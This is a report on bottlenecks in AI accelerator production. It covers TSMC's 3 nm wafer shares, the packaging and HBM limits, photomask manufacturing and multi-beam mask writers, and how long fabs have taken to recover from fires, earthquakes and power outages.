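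Their AI total covers more chips than Epoch AI's, including the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators and the networking chips that connect them, many of which now also use 3 nm. Epoch AI counts only accelerators from four designers, and lists Meta, Microsoft and several Chinese companies among those it leaves out.

The products also changed between the two periods. In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and much of AMD's range are all on N3, most of them for the first time.

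By Epoch AI's count, TSMC was producing about 400,000 wafers a quarter at 3 nm and 576,000 at 5 nm at the end of 2025. At that rate through 2026, AI's 60% share of 3 nm output would be about 960,000 wafers, or a quarter of 3 and 5 nm output combined. Blackwell's 5 nm wafers would add to that. By this rough estimate, AI's share of advanced wafers rose steeply, from about a tenth to over a quarter. The 60% covers only 3 nm wafers, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 12%.

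Patel's wafer count passes the same test. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would take 1.1 million 3 nm wafers, about 70% of N3 output at that pace. The estimated share of just under 60% would make sense if part of the 20 gigawatts ran on Blackwell. Both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so this shows only that the firm's figures agree with each other.

Other sources support the general picture of a shortage but don't confirm the exact shares. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* gives a "ballpark estimate" that demand for leading-edge wafers is 110% to 120% of available capacity. Epoch AI's wafer counts for 2025 are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, which is close for two methods that start from different data. The 86% forecast for 2027 has no independent check yet.

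### How the tightest limit moved

TSMC's advanced fabs were busy in 2025, but mostly with products other than AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, but had to wait for new packaging and HBM capacity. A buyer who already takes 97% of a product can get at most 3% more by outbidding everyone else, while a buyer who takes 12% could in principle get eight times as much.

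Packaging was initially the tightest limit on AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that the four chip designers it covers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. As TSMC expanded that capacity, their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025.

The same four designers' share of HBM, by contrast, rose from 64% to 68% by value through 2024 to 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. Much of the remainder in 2024 went to Chinese companies stockpiling ahead of American export controls, so less of it was spare than it might seem. Samsung alone shipped about seven million stacks to China in December 2024. When the controls closed that market, American designers bought the supply, and Nvidia's share of all HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025.

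Epoch AI first estimated that AI used over 90% of both packaging and HBM in 2025, and its more detailed model gives 87% for packaging and 90% for HBM. The quarterly figures are less certain than the annual ones. The 97% for the end of 2025 includes some production from January 2026, because Epoch AI took the figure from Nvidia's year-end accounts.

In 2026 the limit moved to logic wafers. Chiam and colleagues say that N3 is now one of the biggest constraints on AI chips and that CoWoS is easing, partly because TSMC sees no point in packaging capacity for wafers it cannot make. They expect N3 to run at over 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of the year. TSMC can exceed nominal capacity because it is sending some layers to other fabs and getting more wafers from existing lines.

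AI chip designers can still take wafers from phones, but the number left to take is shrinking. If TSMC moved a quarter of its 437,000 N3 phone wafers to AI in 2026, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. By 2027, with AI using 86% of N3 wafers, moving all the rest to AI would raise its supply by only about 16%.

Those extra GPUs would also need memory, which is in short supply. Makers could switch ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but HBM takes about three times as many wafers for the same number of bits. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if phone and PC makers shipped 25% fewer devices, they would free DRAM bits equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. Because HBM needs more wafers per bit, switching the freed wafers to HBM would meet only about a quarter of that demand. Memory makers also have less reason to switch than before, because the shortage has pushed profit margins on ordinary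 DRAM close to or above those on HBM.

| Period | Tightest limit | AI's share of supply |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Packaging | 98–99% of CoWoS |
| Second half of 2025 | HBM | 92–97% of HBM |
| 2026 | 3 nm wafers, then HBM | Just under 60% of N3 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3 nm wafers and HBM | 86% of N3 |

The last two rows are the most open to dispute. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that memory would stay a bottleneck through 2027 and that advanced wafers would become a more serious one "over the next few years", which puts memory first. SemiAnalysis puts wafers first. The order matters less than it seems because an accelerator needs both, so a buyer who secured more of one would soon run short of the other.

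None of these limits was yet a shortage of scanners. TSMC could not add N3 capacity faster in 2026 because it had run out of cleanroom, the filtered factory space where chipmaking machines stand. Patel expects scanners to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029. Fouquet has conceded a shortfall for 2027 and 2028, which suggests this could happen sooner.

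## What stops if photomasks cannot be made?

A scanner prints only the pattern on the photomask inside it, so even a fab with spare scanners can't start making a new chip design until it has the masks. The effect of a stoppage in mask-making would depend on which step stopped and how long the existing masks last.

### From blank plate to working mask

An EUV mask starts as a blank, a six-inch square of glass that barely expands when it warms. The maker coats the glass with alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, which together reflect EUV light, and then with a film that absorbs it. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, supply most EUV blanks. The mask shop can't easily repair a flaw buried in the reflective layers, so it tries to place the pattern where the absorbing film will cover the flaw.

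Next, an electron beam draws the pattern in resist, at four times the size it will have on the wafer. This takes most of a day. The shop develops the resist and etches away the absorber wherever the mask should reflect light, typically with machines from the American company Applied Materials.

Then the shop looks for defects. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Multi-Beam Mask Writers And Curvilinear Masks Key To 193i* (2024), Glen Scheid, who manages operations at Micron's mask shop, says shops inspect each mask several times. A defect on a mask appears in every field the scanner prints. If the field holds several small dies, the defect may spoil only one die in each field. A large accelerator die can fill nearly the whole field, and the same defect could then ruin every chip on the wafer. With a single die on the mask, the inspection machine also has no second copy to compare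 it with, so it must check the pattern against the design data.

Lasertec, a Japanese company, sells the established machines for inspecting patterned masks with EUV light. Because they use the same wavelength as the scanner, they can find flaws under the surface that other methods miss. KLA and others sell machines that use longer wavelengths or electrons. In an annual industry survey by the eBeam Initiative, a group that promotes electron-beam technology, respondents estimated on average that shops inspected 30% of EUV masks with EUV light in 2023, and they expected 63% by 2026 (Fujimura and Willis, 2024, *12th eBeam initiative survey reports semiconductor industry*). If the 2023 estimate is right, chipmakers made most of their EUV masks without Lasertec's machines, so losing them would probably lower yields before it stopped production. The other inspection methods become weaker substitutes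 as patterns shrink and shops come to rely on EUV inspection.

When an inspection finds a defect, the mask shop removes surplus absorber or adds what is missing, mostly with electron-beam machines from Zeiss. Zeiss also makes the standard microscope for checking repairs, which images the mask in EUV light much as a scanner would. Zeiss, ASML's main optics supplier, is therefore also a critical supplier to mask shops.

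Some masks then get a pellicle, a thin film stretched a short distance above the pattern so that any dust lands out of focus. EUV light crosses the film twice, on its way to and from the mask. If a film let through 90% of the light each time, 81% would remain, and each exposure would take about 23% longer. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, called such losses unacceptable on machines this expensive, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025). Memory makers are especially reluctant to accept them. Another panelist said TSMC is nevertheless converting an old fab to make its own pellicle films.

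Finally, the fab prints test wafers with the new mask and inspects them. An outside mask shop can't do this, because the test needs the same scanner, resist and process as production.

### Why EUV masks need multi-beam writers

For most of these steps, little public information exists about how long they take or how many machines do them. Writing is the exception.

Older mask writers shape one electron beam into small rectangles and stamp them onto the resist one after another, so more complicated patterns take longer. EUV masks are very complicated because designers add tiny features and curves to compensate for the way the scanner distorts the image. At 7 nm and below, a single-beam writer needs more than a day per mask, according to Elmar Platzgummer of IMS Nanofabrication in *Advances in Multi-Beam Mask Writing*. IMS, an Austrian company, developed the multi-beam alternative.

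A multi-beam writer spreads the electrons from one source into a wide beam, then splits it into small beams by sending it through a plate with hundreds of thousands of holes. An electrode at each hole can switch off its beam by pushing it aside. Lenses shrink the array of beams by a factor of 200. A stage moves the mask underneath until the beams have covered the entire pattern, so a dense pattern takes no longer to write than a sparse one.

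One beam is too slow to write a full-field mask. A full 26 by 33 mm field covers 104 by 132 mm on the mask, or about 34 trillion spots at 20 nm each, the beam size of IMS's first production model. To finish in 10 hours, a single beam would have to expose almost a billion spots a second, while 262,144 beams would need to expose only about 3,600 each. Real writers overlap the spots, so the true rates are higher.

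That first model could write a full-size 7 nm pattern in less than 10 hours, according to *MBMW-101* (Klein and Platzgummer, 2016). The newest IMS machines have 590,000 beams and write EUV masks for 2 nm chips more than ten times faster than single-beam writers, according to *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026). At that ratio, a mask that takes a multi-beam writer 10 hours would take a single-beam writer more than four days.

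*Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development*, a conference report by Peters and Stolberg (2023), gives two more write times. NuFlare, a Japanese company and the only other maker of these machines, reported 10 hours for a model with 500,000 beams. A speaker from Samsung, which uses such machines, reported 14 to 18 hours for current EUV masks. Samsung's figure is probably the better guide to ordinary practice, since the makers have reason to quote times from favourable conditions.

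Write times have stayed around 10 hours or more even though the number of beams has doubled. One reason is that mask shops can use a faster machine's extra capacity to write on a less sensitive resist, which gives sharper edges but needs more electrons for every spot.

### How many writers there are

IMS had 50 multi-beam writers in the field in June 2023, according to Peters and Stolberg. A newer total is hard to find, but order figures give a rough estimate. JEOL, the Japanese company that supplies the platform for IMS's writers, received 14 orders for multi-beam writers in 2020 and expected 18 in 2021, according to the trade publication AEI (2021). At 14 to 18 a year, IMS would have added 46 to 59 writers by October 2026, for a total of roughly 95 to 110.

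The real number may be lower. Quartr's *JEOL (6951) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) describes the market for these machines as recovering slowly, with flat results expected. At 10 a year, the total would be about 83. In the eBeam Initiative (2025) survey, 88% of respondents expected purchases to rise over the next three years, but future purchases don't change today's count.

NuFlare's machines add to the IMS total. MarketPublishers' *Global Multi-beam Mask Writer Market Growth 2024-2030* puts IMS's market share above 75%, so NuFlare would have at most a third as many machines as IMS. That share is a market-research vendor's figure and may refer to revenue instead of machines. In total, the world probably has between 80 and 145 multi-beam writers, compared with more than 300 EUV scanners. Some of these writers do research or make masks for DUV layers.

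Trojer and colleagues name Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC as manufacturers for which fast mask writing is critical. These include the main producer of accelerator dies and all three makers of HBM, so a problem at IMS could affect logic and memory at the same time.

If IMS closed, its mask writers would keep working until parts wore out. IMS reports that the chip that switches the beams lasts about two and a half years on average. At that rate, about 40% of its writers would need a new one within a year, and NuFlare's parts wouldn't fit. But NuFlare could supply whole writers. It has sold machines for the 3 nm generation since 2021, and in 2025 it began selling one for 1.4 nm, according to NuFlare's *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026'* (2026). NuFlare would need time to build enough of them to replace IMS's much larger fleet.

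### Where the alternatives are thinnest

| Step | Main suppliers | Where it happens | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Hoya, AGC | At the supplier | The other supplier |
| Writing | IMS, NuFlare | Mask shop | The other maker's writers; single-beam writers, over ten times slower |
| Etching | Applied Materials, others | Mask shop | Another maker's machines |
| Inspection with EUV light | Lasertec | Mask shop and fab | Longer wavelengths, electron beams, test wafers |
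| Repair | Mainly Zeiss | Mask shop | Writing the mask again |
| Check with EUV microscope | Zeiss | Mask shop | Test wafers |
| Pellicle | Several; TSMC is preparing its own | Pellicle maker, then mask shop | Printing without one |
| Test wafers | The chipmaker itself | Fab | None outside the chipmaker |

According to this table, EUV inspection and the EUV microscope each have one established supplier, while blanks and multi-beam writers each have two. The steps with a single supplier are the easiest to work around, because a chipmaker can print a wafer and inspect the result instead. Blanks have no substitute, and the only substitute for a multi-beam writer is a much slower machine.

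Chipmakers' own shops make most EUV masks, says C.U. Jeon, a former Samsung mask-making manager who is now chief technology officer of the independent mask maker Tekscend. Independent shops are only starting to make them. DNP, a large independent shop in Japan, had made EUV masks for research for five or six years but was not yet making them for production in late 2024. Tekscend is investing in EUV masks, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative At SPIE ALP 2026* (2026).

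A chipmaker that lost its mask shop would therefore have few suppliers other than its competitors. Even a willing competitor would have difficulty making the masks, because their patterns include corrections for one fab's scanners and resist. Jeon says in-house shops have an advantage with the newest kinds of correction because the lithography and mask teams are in close contact.

### How long existing masks last

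If mask-making stopped, accelerators already in production would keep shipping. The first losses would be the next generation of chips and any revision of the current one, since even a revision that changes a few wiring layers needs a few new masks. Buyers would receive as many accelerators as before but miss the speed improvement of a new generation.

Chipmakers would also be less able to expand production. A mask can be in only one scanner at a time, and a scanner makes about 48,600 exposure passes a month by Patel's figures, so a product that needs 60,000 wafers a month must have at least two copies of every EUV mask. A fab with only one copy of each couldn't reach that volume without a working mask shop. To make the product at another site as well, the company would need another set of masks.

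Existing masks wear out, because use gradually damages them and so does the cleaning needed to remove particles. Levinson gives this contamination and wear, along with the growing number of EUV layers, as reasons why the number of EUV masks is growing. Chipmakers need several masks per layer because some are out for cleaning and tests, and each has a short life. Most respondents to the 2025 eBeam Initiative survey thought an EUV mask without a pellicle didn't last as long as a DUV mask with one, and 57% thought a pellicle could extend an EUV mask's life by up to three times.

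None of these sources gives a lifetime in months or wafers, and chipmakers don't normally say how many copies they keep. An invented failure rate can still show why the copies matter. Suppose a mask has a 2% chance each month of becoming unusable, and a product depends on 20 EUV masks. With one copy of each, the chance that all 20 survive a month is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%,

and the chance that they all survive six months is about 9%. With two copies of each, a layer fails only if both copies do, and the chance that every layer still has a mask after six months rises to about 77%.

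The calculation treats mask failures as independent. But masks that entered service together and print the same number of wafers would tend to wear out at about the same time, so a second copy would help less than calculated if the fab used both equally. It would help more if the fab kept the second copy in storage.

The effect also depends on which equipment has stopped. If only the mask writers were down, the shop could still clean, inspect and repair existing masks so that they lasted longer, but a shutdown of the whole shop would stop that work too.

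### Why scanners are less interchangeable than they look

The earlier estimate of a 2.5% output loss when one of a fab's 40 scanners stops assumed that any scanner could take over any layer. Masks make such a switch harder. EUV scanners differ slightly, so fabs test a new mask on several of them, as Patel and Ahmad (2023) describe in the SemiAnalysis article *Embracing Chaos*. A fab may then run the mask only on the scanner that gives the highest yield or the most manageable defects. It repeats the tests regularly because it has to service or remake masks from time to time.

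A fab with 40 scanners and 30 products, each with 20 EUV masks, would have 600 masks, or 15 per scanner. If each mask had only one approved scanner, the loss of one machine would leave 15 masks without a scanner. Those masks could belong to 15 different products, so a 2.5% loss of capacity could leave half of the fab's products missing a layer until engineers approved other scanners.

This is the worst case. The fab has already tested each mask on several scanners, so its engineers may know which machine is second best, and moving a mask there might take a few days and slightly reduce yield. High-volume products such as accelerators are also more likely to have copies of the same mask on different scanners. Patel and Ahmad don't say what share of masks runs on a single machine, and they wrote in early 2023, when scanners were less well matched than the newest ones are. Their account still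 suggests that n in the earlier formula is often well below the number of scanners in the building.

Pairing also makes losing a mask more disruptive. The replacement won't be identical to the original, so the fab has to use scanner time to find the best machine for it.

### A mask shop that loses half its writers

Suppose a mask shop has 10 multi-beam writers that run around the clock and take 10 hours per mask, so it can write 24 masks a day. Suppose also that the chipmaker orders 19.2 masks a day, or 80% of that capacity. At 20 EUV masks per set, this is about 29 sets a month, including spare copies. The volume is plausible for a large chipmaker, since Patel and Ahmad say a single fab runs dozens or hundreds of designs a year.

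Now five writers stop. Capacity falls to 12 masks a day while orders continue at 19.2, so the queue grows by 7.2 masks a day. After 30 days, 216 masks are waiting. A new accelerator that joined the end of the queue would wait

216 ÷ 12 = 18 days

before the shop started on its first mask. If u is the share of capacity in use before the loss, f the share of writers left and t the time since the loss, the wait is

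t × (u ÷ f − 1),

or 0.6 t in this example. If the shop had been using half its capacity or less, no queue would form.

| Days since the loss | Masks waiting | Wait at the end of the queue | Delay with top priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 20 hours |
| 30 | 216 | 18 days | 20 hours |
| 90 | 648 | 54 days | 20 hours |

The last column assumes that the shop moves the accelerator to the front of the queue. Ten writers can write its 20 masks in two rounds, which takes 20 hours. Five writers need four rounds, or 40 hours. A company could therefore almost eliminate the delay for one high-priority product by making other products wait longer. One set takes less than 6% of a month's remaining capacity, so the shop could do this for several accelerators without delaying other customers much.

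The fab doesn't need all the masks at once. It prints the layers from the bottom up over many weeks, so the mask shop can write the masks for the lowest layers first and deliver the rest while wafers are in progress.

Using a write time of 16 hours, the middle of Samsung's range, instead of 10 would lengthen the writing with five machines from 40 hours to 64. The wait in the queue wouldn't change, provided the shop had enough writers to run at 80% of capacity before the loss.

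Recovery would take longer than the outage. If all 10 writers were working again after 90 days, the shop could reduce the backlog of 648 masks by only 4.8 a day, the difference between its capacity and new orders. Clearing it would take another 135 days, unless the chipmaker cancelled some orders or moved DUV masks to older writers.

Without any multi-beam writers, the shop could probably still serve one urgent product. At 100 hours per mask, five single-beam writers would need about 17 days to make a set of 20 EUV masks. They would make 36 masks a month, fewer than two sets, instead of the usual 29 sets. It is also doubtful that the masks would be good enough for a 3 nm accelerator. In the survey Fujimura and Willis report, 95% of respondents agreed that EUV masks need multi-beam writers.

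## How long have chip factories taken to recover from stoppages?

The mask shop example assumed a 90-day outage. Chip factories have taken from three to 97 days to recover from real stoppages. Recovery time has depended less on how violent the event was than on whether the fab had to replace machines and whether it kept its power, water and clean air.

### Seven stoppages

| Event | What stopped | Restart | Wafers | Normal output | Cost |
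|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas freeze, February 2021 | Samsung's fab in Austin | Nearly a month | About 71,000 affected | Over 90% after about six weeks | 300–400 billion won ($270–360 million) |
| Fire, March 2021 | One production building at Renesas' Naka factory, Japan | 29 days | No figure | 97 days | $171 million |
| Power cut, 2021 | A TSMC fab for older processes | No figure | 30,000–40,000 affected | No figure | $28–35 million |
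| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | TSMC's fabs | Over 70% of machines within 10 hours | Some scrapped, no number | End of the third day | NT$3 billion ($92 million) |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 | TSMC's fabs | No figure | Some scrapped; up to 20,000 affected | A few days | NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million) |
| Kumamoto earthquake, July 2026 | A TSMC joint-venture fab in Japan | Hours | No figure | 7 days | No figure |
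| Explosion, October 2026 | An Intel fab in Israel | About two weeks | No figure | No figure | About $600 million |

Most of the figures come from the companies. The cost figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. TSMC reports losses after insurance payments, Intel reports revenue it expects to lose, and Samsung reports its own estimate of the damage.

The cost of the Renesas fire and all the figures for the power cut come from a table of past losses in *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (Kanungo, Mubarik and colleagues, 2023). The table dates the Texas freeze to April 2021, when Samsung told investors about the damage, but the freeze came in February. Its date for the power cut, August 2021, may be wrong for the same reason. Its lower figure for Samsung's loss, $286 million, is about $18 million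 too high at the exchange rate its upper figure implies.

After a stoppage, a fab's staff have to make the site safe, restart and recalibrate the machines, work out which unfinished wafers they can save, and refill the production line. These steps overlap, and any of them can be the slowest.

### Making the site safe

A fab can recover from an earthquake within a week. After a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in Kumamoto on 28 July 2026, TSMC's fab there was fully back to normal by 4 August, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026). Staff evacuated, and an inspection found the structure intact, according to Focus Taiwan's *Employees safe, Kumamoto fab structure unaffected by earthquake* (2026). Operations resumed on the evening of the earthquake, Mint's *Japan's quake shakes Kumamoto, the city anchoring TSMC's ₹1.91 lakh crore expansion* reports. The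 next day, the utility systems were running normally and engineers were inspecting and calibrating machines, according to Joseph Chen's *TSMC* (2026), an article in the trade newspaper Digitimes.

An explosion at Intel's fab killed two workers and shut the whole facility for about two weeks. It happened in the plant's yard, according to ynet's *באינטל ישראל שוב חוששים מפיטורים אחרי קריסת המניה*, so the shutdown may have come more from safety work and the investigation than from broken production machines.

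Smoke takes much longer to deal with. SemiMedia's *Fire broke out at Renesas Naka factory* (2021) reports that the Naka fire damaged the pure water supply, the air conditioning and production machines. Workers had to clean the clean room's floor, the space beneath it, the walls and the ceiling, and replace the air filters. About 1,600 people worked on the restoration, and the clean room started running again 21 days after the fire (SemiMedia, 2021).

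### Restarting and recalibrating the machines

Engineers have to check each machine before it can take product wafers again, because a shock can push parts slightly out of line and spoil a scanner's overlay. This work needs skilled people but few new parts, and many teams can do it at the same time.

TSMC gave unusually precise figures for the earthquake of 3 April 2024. Over 70% of its machines were working again within 10 hours, and all of them by the end of the third day, according to TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). Its newest fabs passed 80% in the first 10 hours, Monica Chen and Judy Lin report in Digitimes. If machines came back at a steady rate between these points, the fabs lost the equivalent of about 16 hours of full operation:

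10 × 0.65 + 62 × 0.15 ≈ 16.

The multipliers are the average shares of machines out of action in the first 10 hours and in the next 62. Asiae's *TSMC "Over 80% of Facilities Restored... Construction of New Plant Resumes"* reports that TSMC announced on the night of 4 April that over 80% of its facilities were back, which fits this rate. So does the company's estimate, on the day of an earthquake in February 2016, that over 95% of its machines would be back to normal in two to three days (Taipei Times, 2016).

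Unlike TSMC's fabs in April 2024, Samsung's fab in Austin lost power in February 2021, when a freeze cut off its electricity and water and the state ordered chipmakers to stop. The fab was offline for nearly a month, according to Business Today's *Why chip fabs can't afford to stop*. Samsung said its phased recovery passed 90% of capacity on 31 March, according to Asiae. By late April it was calling the fab "fully normalized", but it is unclear when the fab returned to 100%. The same freeze cost NXP, another chipmaker, about $100 million, according to Kanungo and colleagues.

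The Austin stoppage shows that a fab can lose weeks of production without a fire. When the power fails, the filters stop cleaning the air, the pumps stop holding a vacuum, and temperatures drift. Engineers then have to clean and test machines that may not be broken.

Production can take time to recover even after an orderly stop. Business Today quotes an estimate that a seven-day strike at a 28 nm fab could mean two weeks before the fab returned to high-volume production. In April 2026, a one-day labour action at Samsung reportedly cut contract chipmaking by 58% and memory production by 18% during the affected shift.

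### Saving or scrapping the wafers

A fab can lose wafers even if every machine survives. Some wafers break, some are halfway through a step when the machine stops, and others wait too long between two steps that must follow each other quickly.

Scrapped wafers cost output as well as money. If a fab takes C days to finish a wafer and scraps a share s of its wafers in progress, it loses

s × C

days of output. With 16 weeks in the fab, or 112 days, scrapping 1% of the wafers costs 1.1 days. A fab that restarted within hours but had to scrap 5% would lose 5.6 days, several times what TSMC lost in machine time in April 2024.

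TSMC expected the earthquake to reduce its second-quarter gross margin by about half a percentage point, mainly because of scrapped wafers and lost materials. Half a percent of its expected revenue of about $20 billion is about $100 million, close to the $92 million loss it announced. It didn't say how many wafers it had scrapped.

The January 2025 earthquake was weaker, at magnitude 6.4 against 7.2, but cost more. Magnitude measures the energy released at the source, while shaking at a fab also depends on the fab's distance from the source and the ground beneath it. TSMC (2025) also reported several significant aftershocks through the Lunar New Year holiday, and its wafers were probably worth more by then because 3 nm chips made up more of its output.

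According to SemiMedia's *TSMC reports up to 20,000 wafers may be scrapped due to earthquake* (2025), the press reported before TSMC's statement that up to 20,000 wafers might be affected. If TSMC had scrapped all of them, its loss after insurance would have been about $8,000 per wafer. If all 20,000 had been 3 nm wafers halfway through their 20 EUV layers, redoing the lost work would also have taken 200,000 exposure passes, a month's work for about four scanners. This is a high estimate, because TSMC could probably save some of the wafers and others needed fewer EUV layers.

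Wafers affected by a stoppage aren't always lost. Samsung told investors that the Austin shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers, according to The Korea Times (2021), and its damage estimate works out at $3,800 to $5,100 per wafer. The same calculation for TSMC's power cut gives only about $900. Part of the difference is that TSMC's wafers were made on an older process and sell for less, but TSMC may also have saved many of them.

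### Refilling the line

A fab's deliveries take longer to recover than its machines do. If a fab stops for 14 days and all its unfinished wafers survive, each comes out 14 days late. If none survive, the fab must start over with blank wafers, and it delivers nothing for 14 days plus the 16 weeks it takes to process a new wafer.

Intel's case lies somewhere between the two. Its fab stopped for about two weeks, but the company expects to lose revenue in both the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown*. Its finance chief put the fourth-quarter effect at about $300 million, half of the total, according to Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026). Work resumed at full scale on 1 November, ynet reports, months before Intel expects the losses to end.

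A fab can make up lost output only if it has spare capacity. One that normally runs at 95% of capacity needs 19 days to make up a lost day, and one that runs at 100% never does. TSMC expected to recover most of the production it lost in April 2024 within the same quarter, and it kept its full-year outlook after the January 2025 earthquake. Catching up would be harder now, at least for accelerators, since SemiAnalysis expected TSMC's 3 nm lines to run above nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. A three-day stop that TSMC could make up for in 2024 might now reduce the year's supply of accelerators.

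The Kumamoto earthquake doesn't test this because TSMC's fab there makes 12 to 40 nm chips, which are not used as accelerator dies. An analyst expected the earthquake to have a limited effect on TSMC's third-quarter revenue, according to Focus Taiwan's *Japan quake seen having limited impact on TSMC Q3 revenue* (2026).

### Why a fire can cost months

The Naka fire of 19 March 2021 burned about 600 square metres, or 5% of the clean room on the building's first floor. Renesas counted 11 damaged machines, about 2% of those in the building. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei later reported that the number was closer to 17, according to Evertiq's *Damage at Renesas' Naka factory is worse than thought*.

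| Days after the fire | Progress |
|---|---|
| 21 | Clean room running again |
| 29 | Production restarts |
| 69 | Last replacement machine arrives |
| 73 | Capacity at 88% |
| 97 | Capacity at 100% |

Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) gives the dates of the restart and the full recovery. SemiMedia's *Renesas Naka factory's capacity has recovered to 88% of pre-fire level* (2021) gives the dates for the last machine and the recovery to 88% of pre-fire capacity.

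The time to full recovery follows from three of these numbers. If K is the time to clean the building, D the time until the last replacement machine arrives and S the time to start that machine up, then

recovery time = max(K, D) + S.

For Naka this is max(21, 69) + 28 = 97 days. Delivery took more than three times as long as cleaning, so a faster clean-up would have restored some production earlier but not changed the date of full recovery. In most earthquakes on record, D is close to zero because the fab has few or no machines to replace.

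Naka also shows that a small share of the machines can hold back a much larger share of output. The fire damaged only about 2% of the building's machines, but at the end of May the building still lacked 12% of its capacity. The earlier formula for losing one scanner would predict this if the missing machine belonged to a small group. A fab that runs at full load and loses one of eight machines that do the same job keeps 7/8 of its output, or 87.5%. The last machine to arrive at Naka polishes wafers flat between layers. Renesas may also have been waiting for other machines to start up, so the match could be a coincidence.

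If capacity rose in a straight line from zero on day 29 to 88% on day 73, and then to 100% on day 97, the building lost about 55 days of full production. A similar estimate for TSMC after the April 2024 earthquake gave 16 hours, about 80 times less. The earthquake hit many fabs and the fire only one building, so this compares the effect per fab, not the total loss.

Renesas predicted its recovery time well. Soon after the fire, it expected to need about 100 days, according to Evertiq's *It will take Renesas 100 days to get back on track*. It could predict this because it knew which machines it needed, and their makers could deliver them within ten weeks.

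### Fires and earthquakes at suppliers

Several accidents in 2026 hit companies that supply fabs or build on their chips, and recovery times also seem to depend on the extent of the damage. Episil-Precision, which grows thin layers of silicon on wafers, had a small fire on 28 October at a site with less than 10% of its capacity, and expected to restart within two weeks (Huang, 2026, *Episil-Precision fire hits under 10% of capacity*). GlobalWafers, which makes blank wafers, had a fire at its Italian plant on 20 July and had only partly resumed operations eight weeks later, slightly ahead of schedule (Monica Chen, 2026, *GlobalWafers partially resumes Italy plant, restarts EPI production*). That fire was on a line for 200 mm wafers, whereas accelerators use 300 mm ones.

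A larger fire burned about a third of a Panasonic plant in Taiwan that makes materials for the circuit boards in AI servers, according to *Уничтоженный взрывами завод Panasonic ставит под угрозу стабильные поставки серверов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The research firm TrendForce estimates that the accident could affect about 4% of the world's supply of high-grade board materials and that recovery could take several months. Part of that time is for customers to approve the rebuilt lines, which they must do even after the machines are repaired.

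Two fires in less than two weeks also disrupted memory maker SK Hynix's campus in Cheongju, South Korea, in June and forced thousands of workers to evacuate, according to *Second fire in less than two weeks* (Tsai, 2026).

In January 2022, a fire broke out at ASML's plant in Berlin, which makes components for its scanners. Later that month, ASML said it expected no significant effect on the number of machines it would ship that year. This is reassuring, but the fire affected only part of one plant, and ASML had time to rearrange its work before components ran short.

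An earthquake can stop a fab and its suppliers at once. The Kumamoto earthquake also halted two plants of Tokyo Electron, a maker of chipmaking machines, until the following day. A longer halt would have delayed any replacement machines that a damaged fab nearby needed.

### How far the record falls short of a loss of EUV scanners

There seems to be no publicly known case of a fab losing a large share of its EUV scanners. TSMC said the April 2024 earthquake damaged none of its EUV scanners. In its annual report, TSMC says the 2024 and 2025 earthquakes damaged machinery and equipment, but its statement on the January 2025 earthquake doesn't mention scanners.

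Most of the other fabs in the record had no EUV scanners. Kumamoto's 12 to 40 nm chips don't need them, and neither do the 10 nm-class chips that Intel makes in Israel. Austin and Naka also made older types of chip. Fabs began using EUV for volume production only around 2019, so the record of how accidents affect these machines is short.

The April 2024 earthquake is therefore the only well-documented test, and the shaking at the fabs was moderate. TSMC put the strongest shaking there at 5, presumably on Taiwan's intensity scale, which runs to 7. In Kumamoto the shaking reached 7 on Japan's scale in the worst-hit area, but the fab there had no EUV scanners. How well a fab full of EUV scanners would recover from shaking that strong is unknown.

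Companies also rarely say how many wafers they scrapped, and none of these statements includes the date when deliveries of finished chips returned to normal. Companies want to reassure customers, and the Naka machine count suggests that their first estimates can be too low. Small stoppages may never become public, which would make the average recorded recovery longer than the true average.

Naka is the closest parallel to a fab that lost its scanners, but Renesas received its last replacement tool after 69 days. A new EUV scanner takes more than a year to arrive and then months to install. With 12 months for delivery and an illustrative four for installation, the Naka formula gives 16 months, about five times as long as Renesas needed. This assumes that ASML delivers all the replacements together and that no other chipmaker gives up its place in the queue.

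## Can other processes or other factories fill the gap?

A fab that had to replace its EUV scanners might wait 16 months. In the meantime, chipmakers could print some layers with DUV scanners, make accelerators on older processes, use other fabs or get more work out of the remaining EUV scanners. The table gives rough estimates of how much each option could add and how soon.

| Option | Possible size | Earliest effect |
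|---|---|---|
| DUV exposures in place of EUV | 38–45% of the lost 3 nm wafers, before yield losses | At least half a year |
| Accelerators on 7 nm | Perhaps 6 to 16 gigawatts a year | Half a year for an old design, probably over a year for a new one |
| TSMC fabs outside Taiwan | Little spare output | 3 nm from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Samsung and Intel | Part of the tenth of advanced wafers that TSMC doesn't make | A year or more |
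| Faster EUV scanners | A few percent, or more at a cost in yield | Weeks to months |
| High-NA scanners | A handful of machines | 2028 to 2030 |

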